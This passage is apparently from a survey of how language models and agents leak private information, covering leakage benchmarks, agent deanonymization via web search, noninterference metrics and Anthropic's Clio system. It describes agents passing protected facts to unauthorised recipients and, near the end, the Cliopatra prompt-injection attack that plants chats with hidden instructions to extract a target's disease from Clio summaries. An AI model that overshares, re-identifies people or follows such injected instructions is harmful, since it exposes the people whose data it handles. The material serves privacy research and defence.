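In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested summaries of meetings where an ordinary remark had to be kept from one particular reader, unlike the identifiers in the hospital study, which were private whoever read them. They had GPT-4 write 20 meeting transcripts. In each, three people discuss something about an absent colleague, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and make clear that the colleague mustn't know. They also mention something everybody needs, such as a deadline. The colleague then joins, and at the end a model instructed to preserve privacy writes a summary for everyone who attended.

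Over ten runs per transcript, GPT-4 revealed the secret in 39 per cent of its summaries and ChatGPT in 57 per cent. For 80 per cent of the transcripts, GPT-4 revealed it at least once. When asked to think step by step, the models revealed it slightly more often, in 40 and 61 per cent of summaries, and GPT-4 omitted the public information twice as often. InstructGPT, an older model, revealed the secret only 9 per cent of the time but left out the deadline or other public item 64 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-4. A low leakage rate may therefore just mean that the summary contains little, so a fair test also has to count omissions of information the reader needed. Mireshghallah and colleagues detected leaks by searching for exact strings, so they would have missed a secret that was reworded.

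Newer models have replaced all of those in both studies, so the percentages are out of date, but the tests remain useful. *1-2-3 Check* (2025), for instance, reused the meeting task to try a setup in which one agent extracts the events of the meeting and another then writes the summary.

### What current agents pass on

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large measurement, gave 12 agents built on models from 2026 a set of 936 office tasks that involved programs such as Gmail, Slack and Google Docs. For each task, a hidden list named the protected facts and the people who must not receive them. No task required a leak, because the facts the agent was free to pass on were enough to complete it. A model acting as judge then read everything the agent had sent.

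Of the 12 agents, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code had the lowest leak rate, revealing at least one protected fact in 32.5 per cent of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 94.4 per cent. All 12 completed more than 93 per cent of the tasks, so general incompetence does not explain the leaks. When Guo and colleagues ran every task five times, the share of tasks with a leak in at least one run rose to 46 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 98 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The software around the model also affected the results, as the same Claude model leaked in 43.6 per cent of tasks when it ran in another framework, OpenClaw.

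Guo and colleagues reworded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a "self-contained" briefing, then kept only those on which another agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. Their results therefore don't estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use. In their main example, a recruiting coordinator asks for a summary of where the candidates for a job stand, to send to the engineering manager who is hiring. An agent built on GPT-6 Astra included one applicant's disclosure of a misdemeanour from 2017, although the manager was entitled to see the hiring status but not the background check. However, the coordinator had asked for the source's own wording on anything that "affects where someone stands", and a pending background check arguably does, so a careful human assistant might have made the same mistake.

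Comparisons within the study are more informative than its overall rates, because every agent faced the same tasks. Averaged over the agents, credit card details leaked 17 per cent of the time and US social security numbers 29 per cent, against 77 per cent for travel bookings and 85 per cent for personal preferences. Agents apparently protect information that looks secret. A card number is recognisable by its format, while a hotel booking looks like ordinary business even though it reveals where somebody will be and when. Part of the difference may come from how the study defined a leak. A person who checked a sample of the hidden lists agreed with 94 per cent of the protected items, but thought some preferences were fine to share with hotel staff.

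Agents also copy values exactly, especially when they fill in a tool's fields rather than write prose. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) examined what agents put into tool calls when they had access to a protected profile with four fields. Of 120 sessions, 60 leaked, and every configuration tested leaked at least once. The leaking sessions contained 195 exact copies of protected fields, an average of 3.25 each. Agents tended either to withhold the profile or to pass on most of it, so an average such as "40 per cent of fields leaked" would describe almost none of the sessions.

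The amount of sensitive material an agent reads also affects how often it leaks. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents in company settings, gave GPT-5 between one and twelve sensitive entries, along with an equal number that it needed for the task. As the number grew, GPT-5 leaked a smaller share of the sensitive details, but more of its messages contained a violation. Both can happen because each additional secret is another chance for a message to leak something. If an agent leaks its only secret half the time, half of its messages leak. If it has twelve secrets and leaks each independently one time in ten, about 72 per cent of its messages (1 − 0.9¹²) leak at least one. An organisation deciding whether a message can go out needs the rate per message.

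### Messages between agents

Most of these tests measure what an agent finally sends to a person. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) also measured what agents send to each other. The researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and company administration. Each contains a store of sensitive fields, typically 29, and two experts in the relevant field decided which ones the task needs, usually about three. Every scenario ran twice on each of five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinating agent that delegated work to a second. This gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

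With two agents, 27.2 per cent of the final outputs leaked a field that the task didn't need, compared with 43.2 per cent with a single agent. But 68.8 per cent of the two-agent runs leaked such a field in the messages between the agents, and 46.7 per cent in their shared memory. In 41.7 per cent of the runs, the leak was only in this internal traffic, so an auditor who read only the final output would have missed it. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a scheduling agent whose appointment confirmation had no problems, although the agent had included the patient's full medical record in its request to a verification agent.

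All five models leaked more in internal messages than in their output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3 per cent of outputs and 28.1 per cent of runs' internal messages, GPT-4o in 17.2 and 76.8 per cent, and Mistral Large in 47.5 and 96.2 per cent. These models are out of date, so the figures don't give the rates for current ones. A plausible cause of the gap is that an agent delegating a task tends to hand over the whole context, which newer models may also do.

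How much the gap matters depends on who receives the message. *AgentLeak* counts any unneeded field as a leak, even between two agents of the same company, on the principle that nobody should share more than a task requires. If both agents are allowed to read the record, the message releases nothing to anyone the label excludes. The message does release data to excluded parties if the second agent belongs to a supplier or keeps logs that outsiders can read. El Yagoubi and colleagues draw this distinction and say they mainly measure excess sharing, not actual breaches.

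The paper's explanation for its leak rates is inconsistent with its results. In separate tests without an attacker, only 28 to 35 per cent of runs leaked between agents, and the paper attributes the higher overall figure to attacks. But in the main experiment, the rate was 69.3 per cent without an attack and 66.3 per cent under the strongest attacks. Something else must explain the difference, perhaps the choice of scenarios, and the true rate for ordinary use remains unclear.

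On one set of tasks, an output filter cut leaks in final outputs from 48 to 1 per cent but left the leak rate in messages between agents unchanged at 31 per cent. When El Yagoubi and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to those internal messages, on 120 scenarios, their leak rate fell from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent. The task success rate also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent, because agents sometimes needed what the filter removed.

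El Yagoubi and colleagues sorted 226 leaks by type. Eighteen repeated a planted marker exactly, and 24 contained a structured item such as a social security number. In the other 184, about four in five of the leaks, the model had reworded the content. For example, it wrote that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" instead of giving the diagnostic code, or that a balance "exceeds $50,000" instead of giving the exact sum. In a test set, searching for markers and known formats caught 18 per cent of the leaks. Adding a language model as judge raised this to 93 per cent, with false alarms on about 5 per cent of the harmless passages.

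When one model judges another's leaks, the result may depend on the judge. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, combined text matching with a model judge, then swapped in a different judge as a check. The verdict stayed the same in 99.8 per cent of the scenarios. The verdicts were therefore consistent, but two judges may share a blind spot, as GPT-4o and Presidio did with pronouns.

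### Translation and paraphrase

There is much less direct evidence on translation. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Machine Translation at the Inference Stage*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the research as scarce, and their own work protects a text from the company that runs the translation service, not from the reader of the result. But their data offer an indirect measure of how many details survive. Annotators marked the private names, places, organisations, times and quantities on both sides of 5,636 Chinese-English sentence pairs from standard translation tests and published financial reports. Their counts total 19,231 private items in the Chinese and 18,257 in the English, or 95 per cent as many. The figure is 96 per cent for personal names and 92 per cent each for times and quantities.

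The missing 5 per cent isn't necessarily lost information, because one language may repeat a name where the other uses a pronoun, or write "the same day" where the other repeats the date. The totals also don't show that each item matches its counterpart. The study used ordinary parallel texts, not texts that a language model produced for it.

A faithful translation has a residual leakage of nearly 100 per cent by definition, because a reader can recover the original from it. The few exceptions come from grammar. For example, Finnish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a Finnish version of the doctors' summaries would have hidden gender, the only detail they leaked.

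Translation makes a leak harder to detect. A filter that searches outgoing mail for words from a Swedish memo will not find "cancerbehandling" in a text that says "cancer treatment", and a search for "3,1 miljoner" misses "3.1 million" because Swedish uses a decimal comma. The name "Lindqvist" would still trigger the filter, unless the target language uses another script.

A paraphrase can't change a name or an exact figure, because there is no other way to say it. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) describes a method in which a model rewords phrases so that nobody can find the original document by searching for them. The instructions suggest synonyms, small insertions and changes of tense, but if the phrase is a name or a highly specific term, the model must replace it with a redaction mark.

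Deletion followed by paraphrase may not be enough either. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) applies both steps to transcripts of companies' quarterly earnings calls. A model masks the identifying details, then a model is tested on whether it can still name the company or the date. If it can, a model paraphrases the transcript and the test runs again, for up to three rounds. After the third round, the procedure keeps the last version even if it fails the test. That may be reasonable in research on how much information anonymising destroys, but it would be the wrong default for confidential data because it lets through texts that can still be identified.

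### Scoring the four Lindqvist replies

The four replies to the supplier score differently on these measures depending on what counts as protected. A list in the style of the hospital study would contain four identifiers from the memo: Maria Lindqvist's name, her age, the city and the date of 14 March. The company would care about more, and its list might have eight facts: her name, age, post, illness and diagnosis, the end of her leave, the planned closure and the expected saving. For simplicity, the table counts facts instead of tokens.

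| Reply | Identifiers kept, of four | Company's facts kept, of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Full translation | 4 | 8 |
| Paraphrase without the name | 3 | 7 |
| One-sentence summary | 0 | 2 or 3 |
| "20 March is possible" | 0 | 0 |

The translation and the paraphrase fail under both lists. Deleting the name removed one of the eight items, and a detector that looked only for names would have let the other seven through.

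The summary "The head of the lab is away for health reasons and the site is under review" scores differently on the two lists. By the first list, it is as clean as the bare date. By the second, it keeps the post and the illness, and also the closure if "under review" is close enough to count. A matching program can't judge whether it is close enough, and two human readers might disagree. Many of the low leakage rates for summaries are based on lists of identifiers, and this summary would have counted as a success under all of those lists.

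Even the longer list gives her age and her diagnosis equal weight. El Yagoubi and colleagues propose weights of 1.0 for a diagnosis, 0.8 for salaries and other financial data, and 0.5 for a phone number, although their main results record only whether anything leaked. Weights would lower the score of a reply that revealed only her age, but someone at the company would have to choose them, and Lindqvist might choose differently.

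A filter that stops every date would block the bare answer. A comparison with the source would let it through, because 20 March doesn't appear in the memo. The answer would no longer score zero if it were "20 March is possible, once she is back", because the supplier would learn that the delay is due to a woman's absence. Neither detector in the hospital study could be relied on to notice the pronoun. The score of zero also covers only the message to the supplier. The assistant may have sent the whole memo to a calendar agent to find the date, and whether that was a leak depends on who can read the calendar agent's messages.

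## Facts a reader can infer though the text never states them

Suppose the company forbids its scheduling assistant to name staff or mention health or the closure. The assistant tells a supplier, "20 March is possible. The deputy will sign for deliveries until further notice, and from now on we would prefer a month-to-month contract." A matching program would find none of the memo's eight protected facts in this message, but the supplier can still work out that the head of the lab is away for a while and that the lab may close.

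*Inference leakage* occurs when a reader can work out protected facts from a text that does not state them. Matching the text against a list of those facts cannot detect it, so researchers record what a person or a model guesses from the text. For example, *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) trains a classifier to predict patients' recorded race from generated clinical summaries. It counts explicit mentions of race separately to check whether they explain the classifier's success.

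### Rare combinations

Each detail in a text may fit thousands of people while the combination fits only one. Suppose a region has two million people, of whom one in 200 works in a laboratory, one in 200 is on long-term leave and one in 200 moved there in the past year. If these traits are independent, the expected number of people with all three is 2,000,000 / 200³ = 0.25, so anyone who has all three is probably the only one.

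*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) gives a medical example. A named specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date can together identify the record of a child with cancer, even after every standard identifier is removed. An editor who judges each detail separately may keep all three, because none identifies the child on its own.

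### Readers who can search the web

A rare combination of details identifies someone only to a reader who can look it up, which used to take a skilled investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave this job to an agent, using 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts into a profile and removed names, account names and other unique identifiers. The agent then searched the web and tried to name the person. It correctly named 226 users (67 per cent), and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

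A model-written summary without names was therefore enough to identify most of these people. But they had never hidden who they were, and Lermen and colleagues note that such users are much easier to find than most people who write under a pseudonym.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how much web search helps models identify the person a text describes, and which edits to the text protect that person. They had a model write 822 synthetic interviews about the use of AI at work, each based on public facts about a real person. They told the model to hint at direct identifiers instead of stating them, and reviewers removed all personal names. Fifteen model configurations then tried to name the interviewees, most of them with up to ten web searches. The top five correctly named between 47.0 and 48.3 per cent of the interviewees. Without search, three models still named 15 to 28 per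 cent from what they had learned in training.

Finding the right page was the hard part. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, the agents identified them 91 per cent of the time. For six of the configurations with search, 89 to 97 per cent of the answers that the models rated as high-confidence were correct, so an attacker can use these ratings to discard most of the wrong guesses.

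Wen and Li tried several defences on 143 interviews that at least one model had identified. The table shows how often 12 attacking configurations still named the right person, in per cent.

| Edit to the interview | Average attacker | Best attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No further edit | 75.1 | 97.2 |
| Mask named entities | 62.0 | 85.3 |
| Mask named entities, then paraphrase | 45.9 | 65.7 |
| Paraphrase the identifying passages | 48.4 | 72.7 |
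| Delete the identifying passages | 35.1 | 55.9 |
| Replace true details with false ones | 34.2 | 56.6 |

Masking named entities removes the names of people, places and organisations, but leaves phrases that combine a job description with a project and a period of years. Paraphrasing the masked text helped, but the best attacker still identified about two-thirds of the people. Deleting the identifying passages protected people better than paraphrasing them, as one would expect if a paraphrase keeps the meaning. Inserting false details worked about as well as deletion, although several models detected the contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors. A company could hardly use false details in a business message.

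Wen and Li also instructed the attacking models not to identify anyone, which cut the average to 21.6 per cent. But whoever runs the recipient's model decides whether to give it that instruction, so the sender of a summary can't rely on it. In 37 per cent of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name in its searches.

Rewriting can protect people much better when the editor tests it against something like the attack it has to withstand. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) worked with 53 real interviews whose subjects an agent had already identified. A model with web search first listed the details that could identify each person. Another model masked those passages and wrote several sets of replacements, and the system kept the version from which a simulated attacker could infer least. After ordinary masking of named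 entities, three attacking models still identified between 26 and 40 of the 53 people. After the targeted rewriting, they identified between 0 and 7. The rewriting also removed about a quarter of the information that Li and colleagues had defined as useful for research. The figures from the two studies are not directly comparable because they used different people and mostly different attackers.

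The rates are much lower for people who weren't selected for being easy to find. The 53 interviews came from a collection of 1,250 that the AI company Anthropic published, so agents had identified about 4 per cent. Scientists are more exposed because their publications describe their work. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists from the same collection to particular published works. Lermen and colleagues judged from a manual check that their agent had identified 9 of 33 scientists. The subject of an office memo may leave fewer traces online, but the recipient often knows the company and can recognise the head of its only lab in Gothenburg without a search.

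A recipient's agent may also link an anonymised record to a person when nobody has asked it to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents two tables of ten people each and a routine question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. One table was anonymised, and only one person appeared in both. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70 to 80 per cent of the trials and GPT-5 in 0 to 25 per cent. A privacy instruction cut Claude's average from 77 to 7 per cent, while the share of tasks it completed fell from 97 to 92 per cent.

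Ko and colleagues also repeated a well-known attack on anonymised Netflix film ratings. Given only two inexact ratings, GPT-5 picked the right record out of 1,000 in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 56 to 60 per cent for the original purpose-built method. Claude 4.5 did so in 53 per cent, so not every model outperforms the original method.

### Helpful details

The reader of a message often already knows who it is about and lacks only the private fact. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested what assistants reveal to such a reader. The recipient is *honest but curious*: it makes an ordinary request, without tricks, and then guesses what it can from the reply. In one example, an assistant booking a hotel for a user with diabetes never mentions the illness, but asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast.

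Each test combines an invented person's everyday history, three records that point to one sensitive attribute, and a request about travel, meals or a meeting. The attributes include illnesses, religions and money troubles. Huang and colleagues counted leaks only when the assistant could fulfill the request without using the sensitive records. Five models wrote five replies to each request, and another model, playing the recipient, read the replies and guessed the attribute.

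A recipient sometimes guesses correctly by luck, or because of something else in the person's history. To correct for this, Huang and colleagues had each assistant write control replies from the same history without the sensitive records, and subtracted the rate at which the recipient still named the attribute. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of the five replies leaked. "Stated" means that the reply used a word from a fixed list for the attribute. "Inferred" means that the recipient's first guess was right, and these percentages are net of the control rate.

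| Model | Stated, ordinary prompt | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Stated, privacy prompt | Inferred, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 21.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 | 23.5 | 0.9 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0 | 53.7 | 2.9 | 23.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2 | 59.7 | 14.7 | 33.4 |

The privacy prompt told the assistant not to overshare and to include only the personal details the recipient needed. It almost eliminated stated attributes for the first three models, but it reduced correct inferences by only a fifth to just over a half, depending on the model. It lowered the share of completed tasks by at most 2.3 percentage points. Letting GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer made no consistent difference to inference under this prompt.

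Part of the gap between stating and inferring comes from the word lists. The list for diabetes contains "diabetic" and "T1D" but not "insulin", so a reply that mentions carrying insulin on board counts as an inference. A request for a kosher meal also counts as an inference. Most people would say that both replies disclose the fact outright. A clearer case of inference is a request for a quiet room away from the lifts, which led the recipient to guess insomnia. The rates are also higher than they would be for a single message, because a leak is counted if any of five replies reveals the attribute.

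When Huang and colleagues removed the name of an attribute, such as a diagnosis, from the records but kept the surrounding facts, GPT-6.1 Sol's rate under the privacy prompt fell only from 21.0 to 20.6 per cent. If a tax record lists insulin and glucose monitors, the assistant makes the same arrangements whether or not the record contains the word "diabetes". Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant should still arrange what the user needs but leave out the reason, for instance by asking only whether the room has a refrigerator.

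### What a text avoids

Leaving something out can itself be informative, as with the assistant that explains every absence except medical ones. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found a less obvious version of this. They gave eight models a secret number with instructions never to reveal it, then made harmless requests, such as for a list of numbers of the same length. A model that is trying to protect 47 tends to leave 47 out of its lists. Fairoze and colleagues call this *suppression* and measure it as

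suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the secret) / (how often it would by chance),

so that a model that never writes the secret scores 1.

To recover the secret, an attacker first gives the same model many secrets of their own choosing and trains a second, smaller model on the outputs. With the best combination of requests and decoding methods, this recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82 per cent of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6. Two smaller models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more. The attack could not recover other numbers in the same context, because the models avoided only the number they had to protect. When Claude Opus 4.6 had a terse instruction to protect the secret, the attacker did no better than chance, but with a long and emphatic instruction, the attacker recovered 64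 per cent of the digits.

Few business messages contain lists of arbitrary numbers, and open-ended requests leaked almost nothing in this experiment. A second experiment, on routine prose, found a weaker signal. Fairoze and colleagues varied which of 15 facts about a user were in Claude Opus 4.6's context, and trained a classifier to tell from its ordinary output whether each fact had been there. The classifier flagged 64 per cent of the facts that were present, but also 32 per cent of those that were absent. When they tuned it to raise as few false alarms as a model that only looked for explicit mentions, it caught 14 per cent of the facts, while that model caught 8 per cent. The experiment used a single user profile, so it shows that such traces exist but gives little evidence of how common they are. The attacker must also know which model wrote the text, or at least have a similar one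 to practise on, while the recipient in Huang and colleagues' study needed only general knowledge.

### Several texts read together

A summary can be harmless alone and reveal a secret when somebody reads it next to an earlier one. Suppose one summary gives the average pay of a team of ten as 50,000 euros. Then somebody leaves, and a later summary gives 48,000 for the nine who remain. The ten earned 500,000 euros between them and the nine earn 432,000, so the leaver earned

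10 × 50,000 − 9 × 48,000 = 68,000 euros.

The calculation assumes that nobody else's pay changed in between, and the reader has to know who left. Rounding makes the result less precise but doesn't hide it. If the company rounds both averages to the nearest thousand, the first total may be off by up to 5,000 euros and the second by up to 4,500. The leaver's pay then lies between 58,500 and 77,500 euros, which is still clearly above average.

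A rule that permits average salaries allows one summary giving a team's average before an employee leaves and another giving it afterward. Under delimited release, a policy that lists both averages as escape hatches also permits release of the leaver's exact pay, because anyone who knows the headcount can compute it from them. The manager who approved the averages may not have noticed this. An agent that answers each request separately is even less likely to notice, because it doesn't have the earlier summary. Lahjouji and Colaco identify leakage through combination and inference across sessions as the two risks agents are least protected against.

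An agent with several tools can also combine information from them itself and give the reader the conclusion. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report for a manager. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar shows a matching lunch with Jason M., whom the contacts list as a recruiter at a competitor. The search history includes a query about whether non-compete clauses are valid. The assistant concludes that the user may be looking for another job and writes this in the report. A reviewer who checked each tool's result separately would not have found this conclusion in any of them.

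Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 synthetic tasks in which two or more tool results together support a sensitive conclusion. No single result supports it, and the task doesn't need it. The agent chose from six tools, received stored results from those it picked, and wrote its answer. One model judged whether the answer completed the task and whether it stated or clearly implied the conclusion, and a second model reviewed the verdicts.

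| Model | Tasks completed, per cent | Answers that leaked the conclusion, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 97.2 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 98.8 | 87.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 99.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.7 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.1 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.2 | 86.4 |

Leakage rose with the number of sources the agent had to combine, from 79 per cent of answers with two sources to 93 per cent with five, so spreading a secret across more sources did not make it safer. When four of the models reasoned before answering, their leakage fell from 89 to 81 per cent, and the best privacy instruction lowered it further, to 70 per cent.

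These rates are weak evidence about ordinary office work, because Qiao and colleagues designed every task so that each result the agent needed also contained part of the secret. On these tasks, the models rarely separated the conclusions they could draw from those the reader needed. Training can improve this somewhat. After Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on examples of safe and unsafe answers, its leakage on a separate set of tasks fell from 78 to 65 per cent, and it still completed 97 per cent of them.

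### Paired worlds that differ only in the secret

The test for noninterference, which compares replies to memos that differ only in the secret, can detect any of these leaks. He, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Indistinguishable Agents*, used this idea both to measure leaks and to train an agent. They write each task in two versions, called *twin worlds*, which share everything the task needs, such as a shoe size, and differ only in private details. The agent works in one of the two worlds, picked at random. An observer who knows both sets of private details sees what the agent did and guesses which world it was in. The observer's *distinguishing advantage* is

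Adv = |2 × Pr(correct guess) − 1|,

which is 0 for coin-tossing and 1 for an observer who is always right. If no observer can do better than 0, the agent's visible behaviour has the same probabilities in both worlds, which is noninterference for that pair of secrets.

A tester could write a second version of the Lindqvist memo in which the head of the lab is on parental leave and the lab is about to expand, but the earliest delivery date is still 20 March. The bare answer would be the same for both versions, but the message asking for a month-to-month contract would presumably appear only for the original.

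He and colleagues found that an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B leaked a lot while shopping online, mainly in its messages to the shop's own AI assistant. The observer reached an advantage of 0.56, meaning it picked the right world 78 per cent of the time. Even in episodes where a judge found no mention of a private detail, the advantage was between 0.23 and 0.29. In one such episode, the user had described a spouse's gender transition, and the agent told the shop that the customer was "going through a personal transition".

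In training, the agent earns a reward for completing the task and loses some of it according to how strongly its behaviour points to the true world. A second model estimates this by comparing the two candidate secrets with and without seeing the agent's behaviour, and taking the difference. On a harder version of the shopping tasks, this training cut the advantage from 0.81 to 0.03 and raised task success from 59 to 84 per cent. Penalising only explicit mentions left the advantage at 0.51, while training for task success alone raised it to 0.91.

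The results were weaker for written messages, which are closer to summaries. The observer's advantage fell from 0.59 to 0.19, so it still chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and the messages became slightly less helpful. He and colleagues also trained each version of the agent only once. A low measured advantage never proves noninterference, because a better observer might notice something the tested ones missed. One observer trained specifically on the agent's own shopping behaviour did no better than chance, which is some reassurance.

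### Counting only what the text adds

Nearly any useful text lets a reader infer something it doesn't state. A delivery date three weeks later than planned, for example, suggests that something is wrong at the lab. Because such inferences are so common, the usual way to measure leakage meaningfully is to compare what a reader infers from the text with what they could have guessed without it, as Huang and colleagues did with their control replies.

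He and colleagues split the leak into a part that the task makes unavoidable and a part that the agent adds. Let S be the secret, C the information that the task requires the agent to convey, and V everything the observer sees. If I(S; V) is the amount that V reveals about S, in bits, then

I(S; V) = I(S; C) + I(S; V | C).

The first term on the right is what the required information reveals by itself, such as the late delivery date. No wording can reduce it, so if it is too large, the company has to refuse the task. The second term is what the reply reveals beyond that. Comparing twin worlds measures only this second term, because both worlds require the same C. Somebody still has to decide what belongs in C, and a supplier considering a five-year contract would include the closure.

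Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, express the same idea as a score. If a reader gives the true answer a probability of π without the text and p with it, then

leakage = (p − π) / (1 − π), or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose the supplier thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a lab head's long absence is due to illness. A reply that raises that estimate to 37 per cent scores 0.1, and one that makes the supplier certain of illness scores 1.

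Duong and colleagues show how this score can go wrong. They tested an editor that replaced every sign of a patient's sex with the opposite one, so that "he" became "she" and "wife" became "husband". In a set of medical cases, this led the reading model to infer the wrong sex for 74 per cent of patients. The editor got the best privacy score of all those tested on these cases, because the score counts a wrong inference as zero leakage. But the text still contained the information, and when Duong and colleagues told the reading model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 25 to 77 per cent. The distinguishing advantage avoids this mistake because an observer who is consistently wrong scores as high as one who is consistently right.

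The baseline also has to stay fixed over a series of messages. Suppose the supplier starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that the lab will close, and each of three replies doubles the odds, raising the suspicion to 18, then 31, then 47 per cent. A company that compares each reply with what the supplier believed just before it will see three modest gains and may approve them all. To see the whole leak, the company has to measure from what the supplier believed before the first reply, and it has to apply any cumulative limit on disclosures from the same point.

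## Summaries of many people's conversations, and attackers who write into them

An organisation can also release one summary of thousands of texts. For example, an AI developer may want to know what people use its assistant for without letting its staff or the public read the conversations. It can have a model read them and publish only what large groups of conversations have in common. This is still declassification, because the summary's readers are not allowed to read the conversations, but it looks much safer than writing to a supplier about one memo. If 500 people asked about tiredness during cancer treatment, reporting that seems to reveal nothing about any one of them.

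The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which the AI company Anthropic built to study conversations with its assistant, Claude, and now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (*Clio*, 2024) used a model to read the conversations because people tell Claude sensitive things and send it millions of messages a day, far more than any team could review. They estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

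### How Clio works

Suppose Maria Lindqvist asks Claude how to cope with tiredness and mentions that she is 47, runs a lab in Gothenburg and is on leave for cancer treatment. Clio would handle her conversation in five steps.

1. A small model answers a fixed question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, in a sentence or two. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other personal details. For Lindqvist, it might write that the user wanted advice on tiredness during cancer treatment.
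2. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and sorts neighbouring answers into clusters.
3. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster, along with some from nearby clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence description. Tamkin and colleagues say that its instructions also forbid private information.
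5. Another model audits each title and description on a scale from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and the system removes those that score 1 or 2.

Lindqvist's question might end up under a title such as "Advise on managing the side effects of medical treatment". Tamkin and colleagues count a text as private if it could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a firm of 15. They rely on the steps to catch each other's failures, and don't claim that any one step guarantees privacy. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it leaves out the minimum cluster size and the audit, can trace results to accounts, and restricts access to a few staff.

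To test the whole system, Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditing model on 5,000 conversations at three stages. It gave a score of 1 or 2 to about 10 per cent of the raw conversations and 1.5 per cent of the short answers, and scored none of the final descriptions below 4. These results depend on the auditor's accuracy, so they also tested the auditor on 1,237 cluster descriptions, about half of which contained fictional private details they had inserted. It classified 98 per cent correctly.

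The inserted details included names, addresses and financial information, so the result is weaker evidence about details that identify someone only to a reader who already knows that person. Nobody in either test was trying to extract information, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that several steps might fail together.

### An attacker who supplies the crowd

Anyone with a Claude account can write text that Clio may later read. An attacker can therefore try *prompt injection*, which means placing text in a model's input to make it follow the attacker's instructions. *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) presents a prompt injection attack that gets through all of Clio's steps. The paper first appeared in March 2026, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has accepted it.

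The attacker knows a few facts about the target, such as age, gender and a symptom, and wants to learn which disease the target mentioned to the assistant. The attack has four stages:

- The attacker writes chats about a person with the same age, gender and symptom, so that they will land in the same cluster as the target's chat.
- Hidden instructions in these chats make the first model copy a further instruction into its answer. That instruction later makes the summarising model include any medical history it finds in the cluster.
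- The attacker submits one chat fewer than the minimum cluster size. If the minimum is 50 and the attacker plants 49, the system discards the cluster unless a genuine chat joins it.
- The attacker searches the published descriptions for the known facts and reads off the disease.

The minimum cluster size was supposed to hide each person among at least 49 others, but here the attacker wrote the other 49 conversations. The attacker can also infer from the cluster's publication that it includes somebody matching the target.

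A passive reader learns much less. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen et al., 2025) tested a simplified version of Clio with an observer who tried to tell from the summaries whether a particular medical conversation had been in the data. The observer scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Robust declassification requires that an active attacker learn no more than a passive one, so a system fails this requirement if it leaks little to this observer but reveals someone's disease to an attacker who writes into it.

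### What the attack recovered

Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio rather than Anthropic's live system, at first with the audit switched off. They ran it on 1,000 real chats from the public collection WildChat, plus one target chat at a time from a set of 100 synthetic medical chats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the synthetic chats about invented patients from a database of 47 diseases. The attacker knew the list of diseases, which models the system used, and its minimum cluster size.

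As a baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed the disease from the patient's age, gender and one symptom, without seeing any summaries. It was right for 22 of the 100 targets. The table shows the attack's results with the same three facts. In the simple version, a program searched the descriptions for matching words, and in the stronger version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read them all. Both versions guessed when they found nothing. The last column counts the targets for which the simple version found a disease in a description.

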